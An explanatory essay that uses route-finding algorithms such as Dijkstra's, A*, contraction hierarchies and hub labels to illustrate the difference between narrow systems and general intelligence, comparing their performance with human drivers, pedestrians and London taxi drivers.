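# Narrow optimisers and general intelligence: what a route-finding algorithm shows

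## Narrow systems, general intelligence and the route-finding example

A route-finder is a program that takes a road map and two places and returns the best route between them, usually the quickest. Most people with a smartphone have one. If someone in Marseille enters an address in Lille, the program almost instantly returns turn-by-turn directions for a route of about a thousand kilometres, faster than any navigator could plan it with a paper atlas. But the program cannot judge whether the trip is worth making, so it would return the same route if the driver were going to a wedding that had already taken place.

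Researchers call a program like this a narrow system and contrast it with general intelligence, the all-round competence that people have. The contrast matters in arguments about what artificial intelligence (AI) is and how much people should fear it. Route-finding counts as AI, though it looks modest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists route-finders among AI's everyday uses, along with hearing aids, machine translation and face recognition, according to the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*'s summary of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

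### Graphs, costs and search

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an output. Long division is one example. A route-finding algorithm works on a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) with links (edges) between some of them. Each edge has a number called its weight. In a graph of an underground railway, the nodes are stations and the weights are the minutes between neighbouring stations. In a graph of a road map, the nodes are junctions and the edges are the stretches of road between them.

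The cost function is the rule that assigns those numbers and adds them up for a whole route. A taxi meter uses such a rule to turn distance and waiting time into a fare. When a driver selects "avoid tolls" in a phone app, the roads stay the same, but the setting in effect gives toll roads a very high cost, so a different route may come out best.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimisation is "notoriously difficult to define" and that he and his co-authors had settled on a mechanistic definition, based on what happens inside a system. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score well on an objective function that is explicitly represented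 within the system. A shopper who compares jars of coffee to find the lowest price per gram is optimising in this sense.

A shortest-path algorithm, the core of a route-finder, clearly meets the definition of an optimiser. Its options are the routes through the graph from the start to the destination. Its objective is to minimise total length, and this is explicit in the program, which adds up the lengths of the links and compares the totals. It searches by extending partial routes link by link and dropping any that is longer than another route to the same point. The definition requires a search for high scores, and reversing the sign of a route's length gives the shortest route the highest score. Hubinger and colleagues count planning algorithms as optimisers because they search through possible plans for the ones that do best, and a route is a simple plan.

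Their definition depends on a system's internal structure, so good results alone do not satisfy it. Their own example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without running any search; the person who designed the cap did the searching. Similarly, suppose a motoring club prints a booklet of the quickest routes between fifty large towns. For those towns the booklet gives the same answers as a route-finder, but it is not an optimiser, because it only lists the results of a search done by whoever compiled it.

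The definition is so strict that, read literally, it might exclude people. Hubinger and colleagues treat human beings as optimisers, but presumably no part of the brain holds a written-out objective that the rest then maximises. A route-finding program is the clearest case of an optimiser under this definition, yet few people would consider it very intelligent. That is some reason to distinguish optimising from being intelligent.

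### Narrow and general

A narrow system, such as a pocket calculator, performs only one task or a closed family of tasks, though it may perform them very well. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used the term "narrow AI" in 2005 for systems that do a specific job at human levels or better. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote him in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* and add that a self-driving car could not submit a legal chess move, even with a chessboard in full view of its camera, and that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall.

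General intelligence is the ability to perform, or learn to perform, a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A neighbour who can plan a car journey, cook for six, talk a teenager out of a bad idea and learn a new card game from one explanation has general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define it similarly, as using information to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. Researchers often define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by comparison with humans. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The two ideas differ, because an animal or a machine could be quite general without being much like an educated adult.

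Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that every intelligence is narrow in some respects and that no sharp break divides the narrow from the general. They point out that people do badly in the deep sea and cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality from 0 to 5, with mastery of a single task at 1 and the whole suite of human cognitive tasks at 5. Researchers also disagree about what such a scale should measure. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) finds the textbook definition of narrow intelligence, intelligence within a single task or domain, inadequate for present-day systems because "language" is hardly a single domain. It focuses instead on how much of the adapting humans have to do, so a system that needs a hundred human interventions per deployment is narrower than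 one that needs ten. These disputes matter a great deal for language models. A route-finder is a useful example largely because it falls at the narrow end by any of these tests, so the disputes matter very little for it.

### Skill and breadth

How well a system does a task and how many tasks it can do are separate measurements. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems along both axes, which it calls performance, or depth, and generality, or breadth. The performance grades compare a system with people. "Competent" means better than half of them, "expert" better than 90 per cent, "virtuoso" better than 99 per cent, and "superhuman" better than everyone. A simplified version of the classification has four cells.

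| | One task or a closed family of tasks | A wide range of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Better than nearly everyone** | A route-finder; the chess program Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence, a cell that Morris and colleagues left empty |
| **No better than an ordinary person, or worse** | A chess program that picks its moves at random | The neighbour with the card game |

Skill and breadth do not rise together, since the top left and bottom right cells, which would be empty if they did, are the easiest two to fill. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, is another example. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) reports its grade in this scheme as superhuman, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report it as virtuoso, one level lower. Neither account credits it with any skill outside Go.

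Animals also belong in the top left cell. Bostrom wrote in 2014, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, that many "machines and nonhuman animals already perform at superhuman levels in narrow domains." His examples were bats, which interpret sonar better than people do, along with calculators and chess programs. Humans have long been outperformed at specialised tasks, and nobody takes the bat's sonar as a sign that bats are about to overtake humanity in other respects.

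### "Narrow" is not "weak"

Some writers use "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI. *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (2016) pairs narrow AI with weak AI and general AI with strong AI, and a table in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* lists "weak AI" as a term related to narrow AI. The philosopher John Searle, who drew the classic distinction between weak and strong AI, meant something else by "weak AI".

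In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) discussed whether a computer can have a mind. He used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, useful for stating hypotheses precisely and testing them. He used "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. Both are claims about what computing amounts to, not classes of machine. Searle accepted the weak claim and attacked the strong one with a thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following rules for matching symbols. His answers look like a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes many replies, and the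 dispute is still open.

Searle's target shows how different the two distinctions are. He was criticising a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants, such as whether a man who stormed out over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. The program was narrow by the definition above, yet its admirers made the strong claim that it literally understood the stories. We can also imagine a machine with every practical ability a person has, and Searle would still say that it understands nothing. A route-finder is narrow whether or not it understands anything, because breadth concerns only what a system can do.

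### Tools and agents

Besides skill and breadth, systems differ in whether they act. A tool reports its best option to a person, while an agent carries it out itself. In this sense, a thermometer is a tool, and a thermostat that switches on the boiler is a very limited agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions of an AI agent from computer science and find that all of them include having an effect on an environment. They illustrate the contrast with two financial adviser programs, one that can only recommend trades and another that executes transactions worth millions without human approval.

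A route-finder on a phone is a tool that gives directions, which the driver can follow or ignore. In a self-driving car, the same algorithm can steer the vehicle because engineers have connected its output to the controls.

A system's ability to act also varies independently of its breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate systems from 0 to 5 on scales that include autonomy (how far a system runs without direction), efficacy (how much it can change, and in how consequential a setting) and generality. They give a Waymo self-driving car 4 for autonomy and 4 for efficacy, but only 2 for generality because it handles only the tasks that make up driving. ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot of 2022, gets 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy and 3 for generality. Although the car is less general than the chatbot, it can hit and injure people.

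### Why routes rather than chess

Chess is the usual example of narrow skill, and a good one, but route-finding is clearer because people understand the method completely and can prove that it works. A traditional chess program looks some moves ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Nobody has solved chess, so the evidence that the program's moves are good is mostly that it wins. In newer programs, much of the skill is in a trained neural network that researchers understand only in part. This makes it hard to refute someone who suspects that these programs have a little general intelligence. A shortest-path algorithm gives no grounds for that suspicion, because a patient teenager can carry out every step on a small map with a pencil, and a short proof shows that no shorter route exists in the graph, as long as no road has a negative length.

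The proof guarantees the best route only in the graph, which may not match the actual roads. If the map still includes a bridge that collapsed last week, the best route in the graph may well run over it. Commercial services also add traffic forecasts, which can be wrong. The search still correctly finds the best route in the graph despite such errors.

Route-finding is also a better example than chess or Go because it has less prestige. People long regarded mastery of chess as one of the highest achievements of the human mind, so a machine that masters it seems generally intelligent. A viewpoint in Communications of the ACM describes this inference as dangerous in the case of Go, because it leads people to trust narrow systems outside the area where they work. Hardly anyone makes this mistake about a satnav. If anything, people make the opposite mistake and stop counting route-finding as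 AI at all. The computer scientist John McCarthy is supposed to have made a similar complaint: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

This leaves two things to explain, the first being why the skill does not carry over to other tasks. A program that can handle millions of junctions without error cannot start a crossword, and more speed or memory would not help. The explanation must lie in how the program works and in what people do for it before it runs.

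The example also bears on risk. Bostrom adds in the same passage that further and more profound issues arise only with machines general enough to replace people in all kinds of tasks. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about optimisers whose objectives and search procedures carry over to the real world, which a sum of minutes on a road map does not. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to illustrate how even a very capable system might remain a harmless adviser. Route-finders have been in daily use for decades and cause little worry. It is much less clear which of their properties explains this, because the program on a phone is narrow and also leaves the driving to someone else, and a future system might keep only one of these properties.

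## How a shortest-path algorithm finds the best route

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published the standard method in a three-page note in 1959. It works on any graph in which no link has a negative length. It starts from one node and processes the others in order of distance, nearest first, until it reaches the destination. Researchers have since made route-finding on road maps many thousands of times faster, but the newer methods build on Dijkstra's algorithm and find routes of exactly the same length.

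### Dijkstra's algorithm on a small map

For every node, the algorithm keeps a tentative distance, which is the cost of the cheapest route to that node so far. ("Distance" here means total cost, so it can be in minutes as well as kilometres.) The starting node gets 0. Every other node gets infinity, because the algorithm has not yet found any way of reaching it. Then the algorithm repeats these steps:

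1. Among the nodes it has not settled yet, take the one with the smallest tentative distance and settle it, which means treating that distance as final.
2. For each link from that node, add the link's cost to the node's distance. The sum is the cost of reaching the neighbour this way.
3. If the sum is smaller than the neighbour's tentative distance, replace the old figure with the sum and record which node the improvement came from.

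It stops when it settles the destination. The records then give the route, read backwards from the destination to the start.

Suppose a map has five towns, A to E, and seven two-way roads, and a driver wants to get from A to E. The driving times in minutes are A–B 4, A–C 2, C–B 1, B–D 5, C–D 8, C–E 10 and D–E 3. Each row of the table gives the tentative distances after the algorithm settles one more town.

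| Town just settled | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| A | 0, final | 4 via A | 2 via A | ∞ | ∞ |
| C | 0, final | 3 via C | 2, final | 10 via C | 12 via C |
| B | 0, final | 3, final | 2, final | 8 via B | 12 via C |
| D | 0, final | 3, final | 2, final | 8, final | 11 via D |
| E | 0, final | 3, final | 2, final | 8, final | 11, final |

B's first value, 4, is the time in minutes by the direct road from A. When the algorithm settles C, it calculates that the route through C takes only 2 + 1 = 3 minutes, so it lowers B's value to 3. D's value falls from 10 to 8 in the same way.

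E gets its first value, 12, from the road C–E. If the program stopped there, it would choose A–C–E, which takes a minute too long. But B and D have smaller values than E at that point, so the algorithm settles them first, and settling D lowers E's value to 8 + 3 = 11. The records lead back from E to D, then to B, C and A. The best route is therefore A–C–B–D–E, even though it goes through every town on the map.

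### Why a settled distance is final

The algorithm never reconsiders a settled node, so its answers are correct only if no faster route to that node can turn up later. None can when no road has a negative travel time. For example, when the algorithm settles C at 2 minutes, the only other road out of A leads to B and takes 4 minutes. Any route to C through B therefore takes at least 4 minutes.

The general proof has the same shape. Suppose the algorithm is about to settle a node X at distance d, and someone claims to have a cheaper route to X. The claimed route begins at the start, which the algorithm settled first, and ends at X, which it has not settled yet. Somewhere along the way, then, the route must pass from a settled node to an unsettled one. Call the first unsettled node on it Y. (Y may be X itself.)

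When the algorithm settled the node just before Y, it checked the link from there to Y, so Y's tentative distance is no greater than the length of the claimed route as far as Y. The algorithm picked X because X had the smallest tentative distance, d, of all the unsettled nodes. Y's tentative distance is therefore at least d, and so is the length of the claimed route as far as Y. The stretch from Y to X has a length of zero or more, so the whole route has a length of at least d and is not shorter than the one the algorithm found.

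This argument assumes that the distances of the earlier settled nodes are right. The start's distance is right because it is 0, and the argument then applies to each newly settled node in turn. The proof uses the assumption that no cost is negative only for the last stretch, from Y to X, but it fails without that assumption.

### Why the program need not list every route

The small map has seven routes from A to E that visit no town twice, so a person could list them and pick the shortest. Larger maps soon have too many routes to list. A town laid out as a square grid, 20 blocks by 20, has only 441 junctions, but a driver crossing from one corner to the opposite corner without ever turning back has about 138 billion routes to choose from.

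Dijkstra's algorithm discards groups of routes at once. When B's distance falls from 4 to 3, the program rules out four of the seven routes, all those that begin with the direct road from A to B. It does not have to check how those routes continue, because the remaining distance from B is the same however the driver got there.

Computer scientists describe the running time by how it grows with the number of nodes, n, and links, m. For Dijkstra's algorithm it is O(m + n log n), which means that for large graphs the time grows at most in proportion to m + n log n. The m term comes from looking at each link, and the n log n term comes from finding the nearest unsettled node up to n times. Searching the whole list each time would take up to n steps, but a priority queue, a data structure that gives quick access to the smallest entry, needs only about log n.

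Logarithms grow very slowly, so the base-2 logarithm of 18 million is only about 24. For the grid town, m + n log n is roughly 4,700, compared with the 138 billion routes.

The exact bound depends on a complex priority queue called a Fibonacci heap. An ordinary binary heap gives a slightly worse bound, O((n + m) log n), but close relatives of the binary heap tend to work best in practice, according to *Route Planning in Transportation Networks*, a survey by Bast, Delling and colleagues (2015).

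### Searching towards the destination

On a road map, Dijkstra's algorithm searches in every direction. For the trip from Marseille to Lille, it would settle Barcelona and Milan before Lille, because both are closer to Marseille. One remedy is to search from both ends at once and stop when the two searches have provably met on the best route, which roughly halves the number of nodes settled.

Another shortest-path algorithm is A* (pronounced "A star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. A* estimates the distance from each node to the destination. It then settles nodes in order of the distance so far plus this estimate, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm uses only the distance so far.

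Adding a sixth town, F, to the small map shows the effect. F is at the end of a dead-end road that takes 6 minutes from A. Dijkstra's algorithm still settles F before D, because 6 is less than 8. If A* has an estimate of 10 minutes for the drive from F to E, which actually takes 17, it ranks F at 6 + 10 = 16. It therefore settles E at 11 and never settles F.

The estimate must never exceed the true remaining cost. If the estimate for D were 10 minutes when E is really 3 minutes away, D would rank at 8 + 10 = 18. E would still have its first value of 12, so A* would settle E too early and return the wrong route. To stop safely as soon as it reaches the destination, A* needs a slightly stronger condition: along any link, the estimate may not fall by more than the link's cost. An estimate that meets this condition and is zero at the destination also never exceeds the true remaining cost.

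Good estimates would make A* very efficient, and with perfect ones it would settle only nodes on best routes. For driving times, the obvious estimate is the straight-line distance divided by the highest speed on the network. This is safe but weak, because few journeys run straight at motorway speed. Bast and colleagues describe the resulting gain as small or non-existent. Assuming a lower top speed would make the search faster, but it might then miss the best route.

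Landmarks give better estimates. Before any driver asks for a route, the program picks a few nodes as landmarks, preferably near the edge of the map, and stores the distances between them and every other node. Suppose Lisbon is a landmark, and the drive there takes nine hours from some junction and four hours from the destination. Then the junction must be at least five hours from the destination, since otherwise driving to Lisbon by way of the destination would take less than nine. These estimates never exceed the true distance, so the program can use the highest one. On average they speed up the search considerably, though for some journeys they hardly help.

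### Doing the work in advance

Landmarks are a modest example of preparing a map beforehand, and other methods do much more of this preparation. White (2015), in *Lower Bounds in the Preprocessing and Query Phases of Routing Algorithms*, describes a preprocessing stage that runs once and may take hours, and a query stage that then uses the results to answer any number of requests.

Contraction hierarchies, which Robert Geisberger and colleagues introduced in 2008, rely on the fact that long journeys soon join a small network of major roads, so minor roads matter only near the two ends. They use only the graph to determine which roads matter. Some programs use official road classes instead, but are then not guaranteed to find the best route.

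During preprocessing, the program ranks the nodes by importance and removes them one at a time, least important first. If the only best route between two of a node's neighbours runs through that node, the program adds a shortcut between them, an artificial link with the combined length of the two links it replaces.

On the original five-town map, suppose B goes first. The quickest way from C to D is through B and takes 1 + 5 = 6 minutes, so the program adds a 6-minute shortcut between C and D. This makes the 8-minute road between them useless. The other pairs of B's neighbours need no shortcut, because the direct road from A to C is already the quickest, and the quickest way from A to D goes through C. D goes next. The quickest way from C to E now goes through D and takes 6 + 3 = 9 minutes, so the program adds a 9-minute shortcut between C and E. A, E and C then follow in that order, and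 the program adds no more shortcuts.

To answer a request, the program puts all the nodes back, keeps the shortcuts and searches from both ends, following only links that lead to more important nodes. From A, the only such link is the road to C, which takes 2 minutes. From E, the quickest is the shortcut to C, which takes 9. The searches meet at C with a total of 11 minutes, the same answer as before, after checking very few links. The program then unpacks the shortcuts, replacing C–E with C–D–E and then C–D with C–B–D, which gives the full route A–C–B–D–E.

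On a real map, the two searches can meet at several nodes, and the first is not always on the best route, so the program has to compare the total distance through each one. Geisberger and colleagues proved that the most important node on the best route is always among these meeting points, and that both searches find the correct distance for it. The method can therefore ignore nearly all of the map and still guarantee the best route.

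Hub labels make the search unnecessary. For every node, the program stores a list, or label, of nodes called hubs, with the distance to each. It chooses the hubs so that any two nodes share at least one that lies on a best route between them. To find the distance from one node to another, it adds the two distances for each shared hub and takes the smallest sum. On the small map, A's label could contain C at distance 2 and E's label could contain C at distance 9, which again gives 11. Programs for real road networks often build the labels from a contraction hierarchy by storing, for each node, the more important nodes that a search from it would reach.

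The speed of these methods depends on the map being a road map or similar to one. White points out that it is easy to construct graphs on which they are no faster than Dijkstra's algorithm. Ittai Abraham and colleagues proposed a measure called highway dimension to explain why contraction hierarchies and similar methods were so fast on road networks. A graph has a low highway dimension if, in any region and at any scale, every long best route passes through at least one of a small set of nodes, much as most long-distance traffic out of a city passes through a few motorway junctions. According to Bast and colleagues, the idea also led to the correct prediction that hub labels would work well, before anyone had implemented them for road networks.

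White proved that, for some graphs with highway dimension h and diameter D (the greatest distance between any two nodes), the average hub-label query takes time at least proportional to h log D, whatever hubs the program chooses. He also proved that choosing hubs to minimise the longest label is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every graph. Programs therefore choose hubs by rules of thumb. A poor choice makes the labels longer and the queries slower, but the answers are still correct as long as the labels of any two nodes share a hub on a shortest path between them.

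### How fast the methods are on a real map

Bast and colleagues compared the methods on a road network of Western Europe with 18.0 million nodes and 42.5 million links, counting a two-way road as two links. They ranked routes by travel time, picked starting points and destinations at random, and reported running times on a single core of a server processor that was ordinary at the time. A microsecond is a millionth of a second, and a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte.

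| Method | Nodes scanned per request | Time per request | Preparation | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's algorithm | 9,326,696 | 2.2 seconds | none | 0.4 GiB |
| Dijkstra's algorithm from both ends | 4,914,804 | 1.2 seconds | none | 0.4 GiB |
| Contraction hierarchies | 280 | 110 microseconds | 5 minutes | 0.4 GiB |
| Hub labels | no search | 0.56 microseconds | 37 minutes | 18.8 GiB |
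| Table of all distances | no search | 0.06 microseconds | about 6 days | 1.2 million GiB |

On an average request, Dijkstra's algorithm scanned about half of the nodes in Western Europe's road network. Contraction hierarchies scanned 280 nodes and were about 20,000 times faster, but needed five minutes of preparation and almost no extra memory. Hub labels were nearly four million times faster than Dijkstra's algorithm and took about as long as five accesses to the computer's main memory.

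The last row is hypothetical. A program could store the distance between every pair of nodes and look up the answer, but the distances would take up more than a petabyte. Hub labels come within a factor of ten of that speed with a tiny fraction of the memory.

The figures make the fast methods look somewhat better than they would in a car. The test measured only the time to find the length of the best route, not the extra time needed to unpack the list of roads. It also ignored banned turns and the time that turning takes. Travel times on the links were fixed, whereas traffic changes them all day. Dijkstra's algorithm is unaffected by this because it uses the current times whenever it runs, but a shortcut or label computed in advance may be wrong as soon as a motorway slows down.

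Customizable methods deal with this by splitting the preparation in two. The slow part uses only the layout of the roads, which rarely changes. A much quicker part then fills in the current costs, and the program repeats this second part when traffic changes or when someone wants routes that avoid tolls or save fuel.

Farhan and Koehler tested such methods on the Western European road network in *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing* (2026), measuring the time to return complete routes. The method they treat as the state of the art, a customizable version of contraction hierarchies, took 524 microseconds per route. Their own method, which combines shortcuts with labels, took about 130 microseconds, and a version that stores more ready-made pieces of route took about 30. Their computer was much newer than the one used for the 2015 figures, so the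 two sets of times are not comparable.

The faster method needs more memory and takes longer to update. Loading new edge weights for all of Western Europe took the older method 9.4 seconds and the new one between 17 and 24 seconds, depending on how much it stored. The older method needed 1.1 gigabytes of memory, while the new method needed between 6 and 17 gigabytes for its 130-microsecond version and between 20 and 71 for its 30-microsecond version.

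Listing the roads took most of the time. In one setting, the new method found the length of the best route in less than 5 microseconds but took about 128 to return the route itself. Hub labels' half a microsecond is therefore a fair measure of how fast a program can compare distances, but not of how fast it can give directions. Farhan and Koehler saved much of this time by handling requests in batches. Many long journeys share the same stretches of motorway, so a program that answers a million requests together can unpack those stretches once and copy them. This reduced the average time to about 19 microseconds.

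Preparation saves time only if many requests use the same edge weights. For a driver whose weights nobody else shares, loading them would typically take longer than an ordinary search without preparation.

### Faster than Dijkstra in theory

Contraction hierarchies and hub labels exploit the structure of road maps. For general graphs, Dijkstra's algorithm with a Fibonacci heap was long the fastest known way to find the distances from one node to all the others when the edge weights can be any non-negative real numbers and the program may only add and compare them.

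Many researchers believed nobody could improve on the n log n part. Dijkstra's algorithm settles the nodes in order of distance, so it sorts them, and sorting n numbers by comparing them takes on the order of n log n steps in the worst case. But someone who wants only the distances doesn't need the sorted order. In 2023 Ran Duan and three co-authors used this to design an algorithm that makes random choices and beats the bound on undirected graphs, where each link can be followed both ways and has the same length in each direction.

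*Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) then presented an algorithm that makes no random choices and works on directed graphs, which can include one-way streets. It runs in O(m log^(2/3) n) time, which beats Dijkstra's bound on sparse graphs such as road maps, where each node has only a few links.

Dijkstra's algorithm keeps a frontier of nodes that it has reached but not settled, and the n log n comes from keeping this frontier in order. The new algorithm makes the frontier smaller. It first runs k rounds of an older method, Bellman–Ford, which passes improved distances along the links without sorting anything. These rounds find the final distance of every node whose best route from the frontier has few links. The best route to each remaining node goes through a pivot, which is a frontier node whose best routes lead to at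 least k nodes. The algorithm passes only the pivots on to the next stage, and there is at most one pivot for every k nodes it still has to deal with. It then divides the problem into narrower ranges of distance and repeats the process.

Two papers from 2026 give faster algorithms. In *A Faster Directed Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm*, Duan, Mao and colleagues choose the pivots with less computation. Their algorithm joins the frontier nodes into small connected groups and tracks only the closest node in each. On directed graphs it runs in O(m√(log n) + √(mn log n log log n)) time. For sparse undirected graphs, Roditty and Kadria, in *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm*, give a randomised algorithm that runs in O(m (log n)^(1/2) (log log n)^(1/4) (log log log n)^(1/4)) time. They leave open how fast an algorithm for this problem could be.

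These results matter more for theory than for drivers. With the figures for Western Europe, Dijkstra's formula comes to about 476 million and the 2025 formula to about 355 million, a reduction of a quarter. The formulas leave out constant factors, and the newer algorithms are much more complicated, so the reduction could disappear in practice. By the same rough calculation, Roditty and Kadria's improvement over the 2023 algorithm would be a factor of about 1.2 on a network of the same size, while contraction hierarchies gained a factor of 20,000.

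People made all of these improvements. The two papers by Duan and colleagues come from Tsinghua University, Stanford University and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, and Roditty and Kadria work at Bar-Ilan University. A program that uses Dijkstra's algorithm computes every route in the same way, however many it has already computed, until somebody replaces the algorithm.

As Duan and colleagues note in their 2025 paper, Bernhard Haeupler and colleagues showed in 2024 that Dijkstra's algorithm, with a suitable priority queue, is optimal up to constant factors if the program must also list the nodes in order of distance. The sorting barrier still applies to this version of the task. Suppose a town has a thousand dead-end roads, all of different lengths, with a farm at the end of each. Listing the farms by their distance from the town means sorting a thousand numbers, and no algorithm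 can avoid that.

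## In what sense the algorithm outperforms people

A route-finding program can be "better than people" in four senses. It can find a better route, which here usually means a quicker one, take less time to find it, guarantee that no better route exists, or cover places that a person has never visited. A postman might immediately name the quickest way across his village and be right every time, but he could not prove it, and he would not know his way around the next county.

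A route-finder achieves all four if its map matches the roads and the quantity it minimises matches what the driver wants to minimise. If either is wrong, it achieves only speed and coverage.

### How often drivers take the quickest route

Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, put GPS recorders in the cars of volunteers in Minneapolis–St Paul for up to 13 weeks in 2008. They obtained usable data on 25,157 trips by 143 drivers. They used the recordings to estimate the speed on each road, then calculated the quickest route for each trip at the time of day it was made. Drivers followed that route exactly on about 34 per cent of the trips.

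Even professional drivers often missed the quickest route in a study of taxis in Shenzhen, China. *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium* (Yildirimoglu and Kahraman, 2018) used GPS records of about 190,000 trips with passengers, all on one weekday. About 28 per cent of the trips exactly matched the quickest route in that day's traffic.

| Study | Trips | Exactly the quickest route | Differing from it by at most 10 per cent |
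|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Levinson | All trips | 34% | 40% |
| Zhu and Levinson | Commutes only | 13.5% | 21.7% |
| Yildirimoglu and Kahraman | Taxi trips | 28% | 38% |

The figure for commutes is surprisingly low, since people who drive to work have many chances to find the quickest way. But commutes are usually longer than other trips, and a longer trip offers more alternatives, whereas a drive to a shop half a mile away may have only one sensible route. For places about 20 miles apart in a straight line, only about 5 per cent of the trips in Minneapolis–St Paul followed the quickest route, even when Zhu and Levinson ignored differences of less than 2 per cent.

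On about half of the trips, the driver's route was less than 30 seconds slower than the quickest one, and on almost 90 per cent it was less than five minutes slower. Five minutes is still about a fifth of the area's average 24-minute commute. A route-finder therefore finds quicker routes than people do, but on an ordinary trip in a familiar city the improvement is usually small.

A shortest-path algorithm would score 100 per cent in both studies because the researchers used one to work out the right answers, so drivers could equal it but never beat it. The American study also used speeds averaged over several weeks. A driver who avoided a traffic jam one morning may have arrived sooner than the calculated route would have allowed, but would still count as having missed the quickest route.

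The drivers who did take the quickest route could not be sure it was the quickest, because they could compare it only with other routes they had tried.

### Walking there one way and back another

Pedestrians also depart from the shortest path, in a way that suggests how they choose their routes. In *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities*, Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used a year of GPS traces from 14,380 people in Boston and San Francisco. They removed straight walks, very short walks and walks more than 80 per cent longer than necessary, because those long walks were probably for sightseeing or exercise. They then compared the remaining 355,000 or so walks with the shortest routes found by Dijkstra's algorithm.

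The walkers' routes were consistently longer than the algorithm's, and the difference grew with the distance between start and destination. As a proportion of the walk's length, the difference grew mostly over distances up to about one kilometre. Misjudging street lengths could explain this, because a longer walk includes more streets to misjudge.

It could not explain another finding, which is that people tended to take different routes out and back. A street is the same length in both directions, so someone who regularly takes a different route each way must be walking further than necessary in at least one direction, unless the routes are equally long. Bongiorno and colleagues tested pairs of places with many recorded walks both ways. The choice of route depended on direction, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, for 32 per cent of the pairs in Boston and 24 per cent in San Francisco.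 Chance would have produced about 5 per cent.

One study suggests that people prefer streets that point towards the destination. In its model, each street's score is its length multiplied by the angle between the street and the straight line to the destination, and the route with the lowest total is favoured. In one example, the pedestrian took a route of 938 metres, although the shortest was 935 metres. The longer route kept closer to the direction of the destination and scored 400, compared with 516 for the shorter one. The angles change on the way home, so the model can favour a different route back.

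The direction model explained more of the walks than a model in which people try to minimise distance but misjudge it. It fitted better for 68 per cent of walks between places 150 metres apart, but for only 53 per cent of those between places one kilometre apart. Bongiorno and colleagues think people may pay more attention to distance on longer walks, when a detour takes more effort.

Carlo Ratti, the senior author, had noticed the pattern in himself as a graduate student at Cambridge, when he realised that he was walking to his office by one route and home by another (Trafton, 2021, *How the brain navigates cities*). Ratti's explanation is that aiming at the destination takes little mental effort and gives a route close enough to the shortest.

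### When a longer route is not a mistake

Not every departure from the shortest path is an error. Zhu and Levinson cite studies showing that drivers also care about having fewer traffic lights, a pleasant view and a more predictable journey time. A pedestrian may take a longer route to avoid a steep hill or an unsafe street, and Bongiorno and colleagues list both among the factors they did not measure. A hill could also explain why someone walks back a different way.

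Drivers can also have good reason to keep to a habitual or simple route. Zhu and Levinson quote the economist Frank Knight's remark that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" once we count the effort of deliberating. Looking for a quicker route takes effort and may save less than half a minute.

Some departures from the quickest route are surely mistakes. Zhu and Levinson cite evidence that people systematically misjudge travel times. In Shenzhen, taxis' routes matched the quickest routes on empty roads about as often as they matched the quickest routes in actual traffic. Yildirimoglu and Kahraman take this as a sign that individual drivers made little allowance for traffic, although their citywide traffic figures suggest that drivers anticipated some of the congestion on major roads. A GPS trace alone isn't enough to tell whether a particular driver made a mistake. Showing the driver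 the quicker route and seeing whether they switched to it would help.

The quickest route for one driver is also not always the best for everyone. Yildirimoglu and Kahraman also calculated routes that would minimise the total travel time of all drivers, by counting the delay each driver causes others as well as the driver's own travel time. These routes send some drivers on detours so that the rest can move faster. Only about 18 per cent of the taxi trips matched them exactly. A route-finder that minimises one driver's travel time would not return these routes either, because its cost function leaves out the delay to others.

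A programmer can include many of these preferences in the costs, but somebody has to say what they are and how many minutes each is worth. A walker can avoid a dark street without putting a number on that preference.

### How London taxi drivers plan

London's licensed taxi drivers are among the best human route planners. Their training, known as the Knowledge, often takes four years and requires them to name the streets of a route in order from memory.

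*London taxi drivers exploit neighbourhood boundaries for hierarchical route planning* (Griesbauer, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues, 2025) analysed 354 routes described by 43 of these drivers. Each driver heard a start and a destination, such as Chelsea Harbour and the London heliport, and called out the streets as in the licensing examination. On average, the drivers paused for 13.8 seconds before naming the first street and 1.8 seconds between one street and the next. For a typical route of about 11 streets, the pauses added up to around half a minute. Contraction hierarchies, as the previous section described, take about a ten-thousandth of a second to find the length of the best route on a map of Western Europe.

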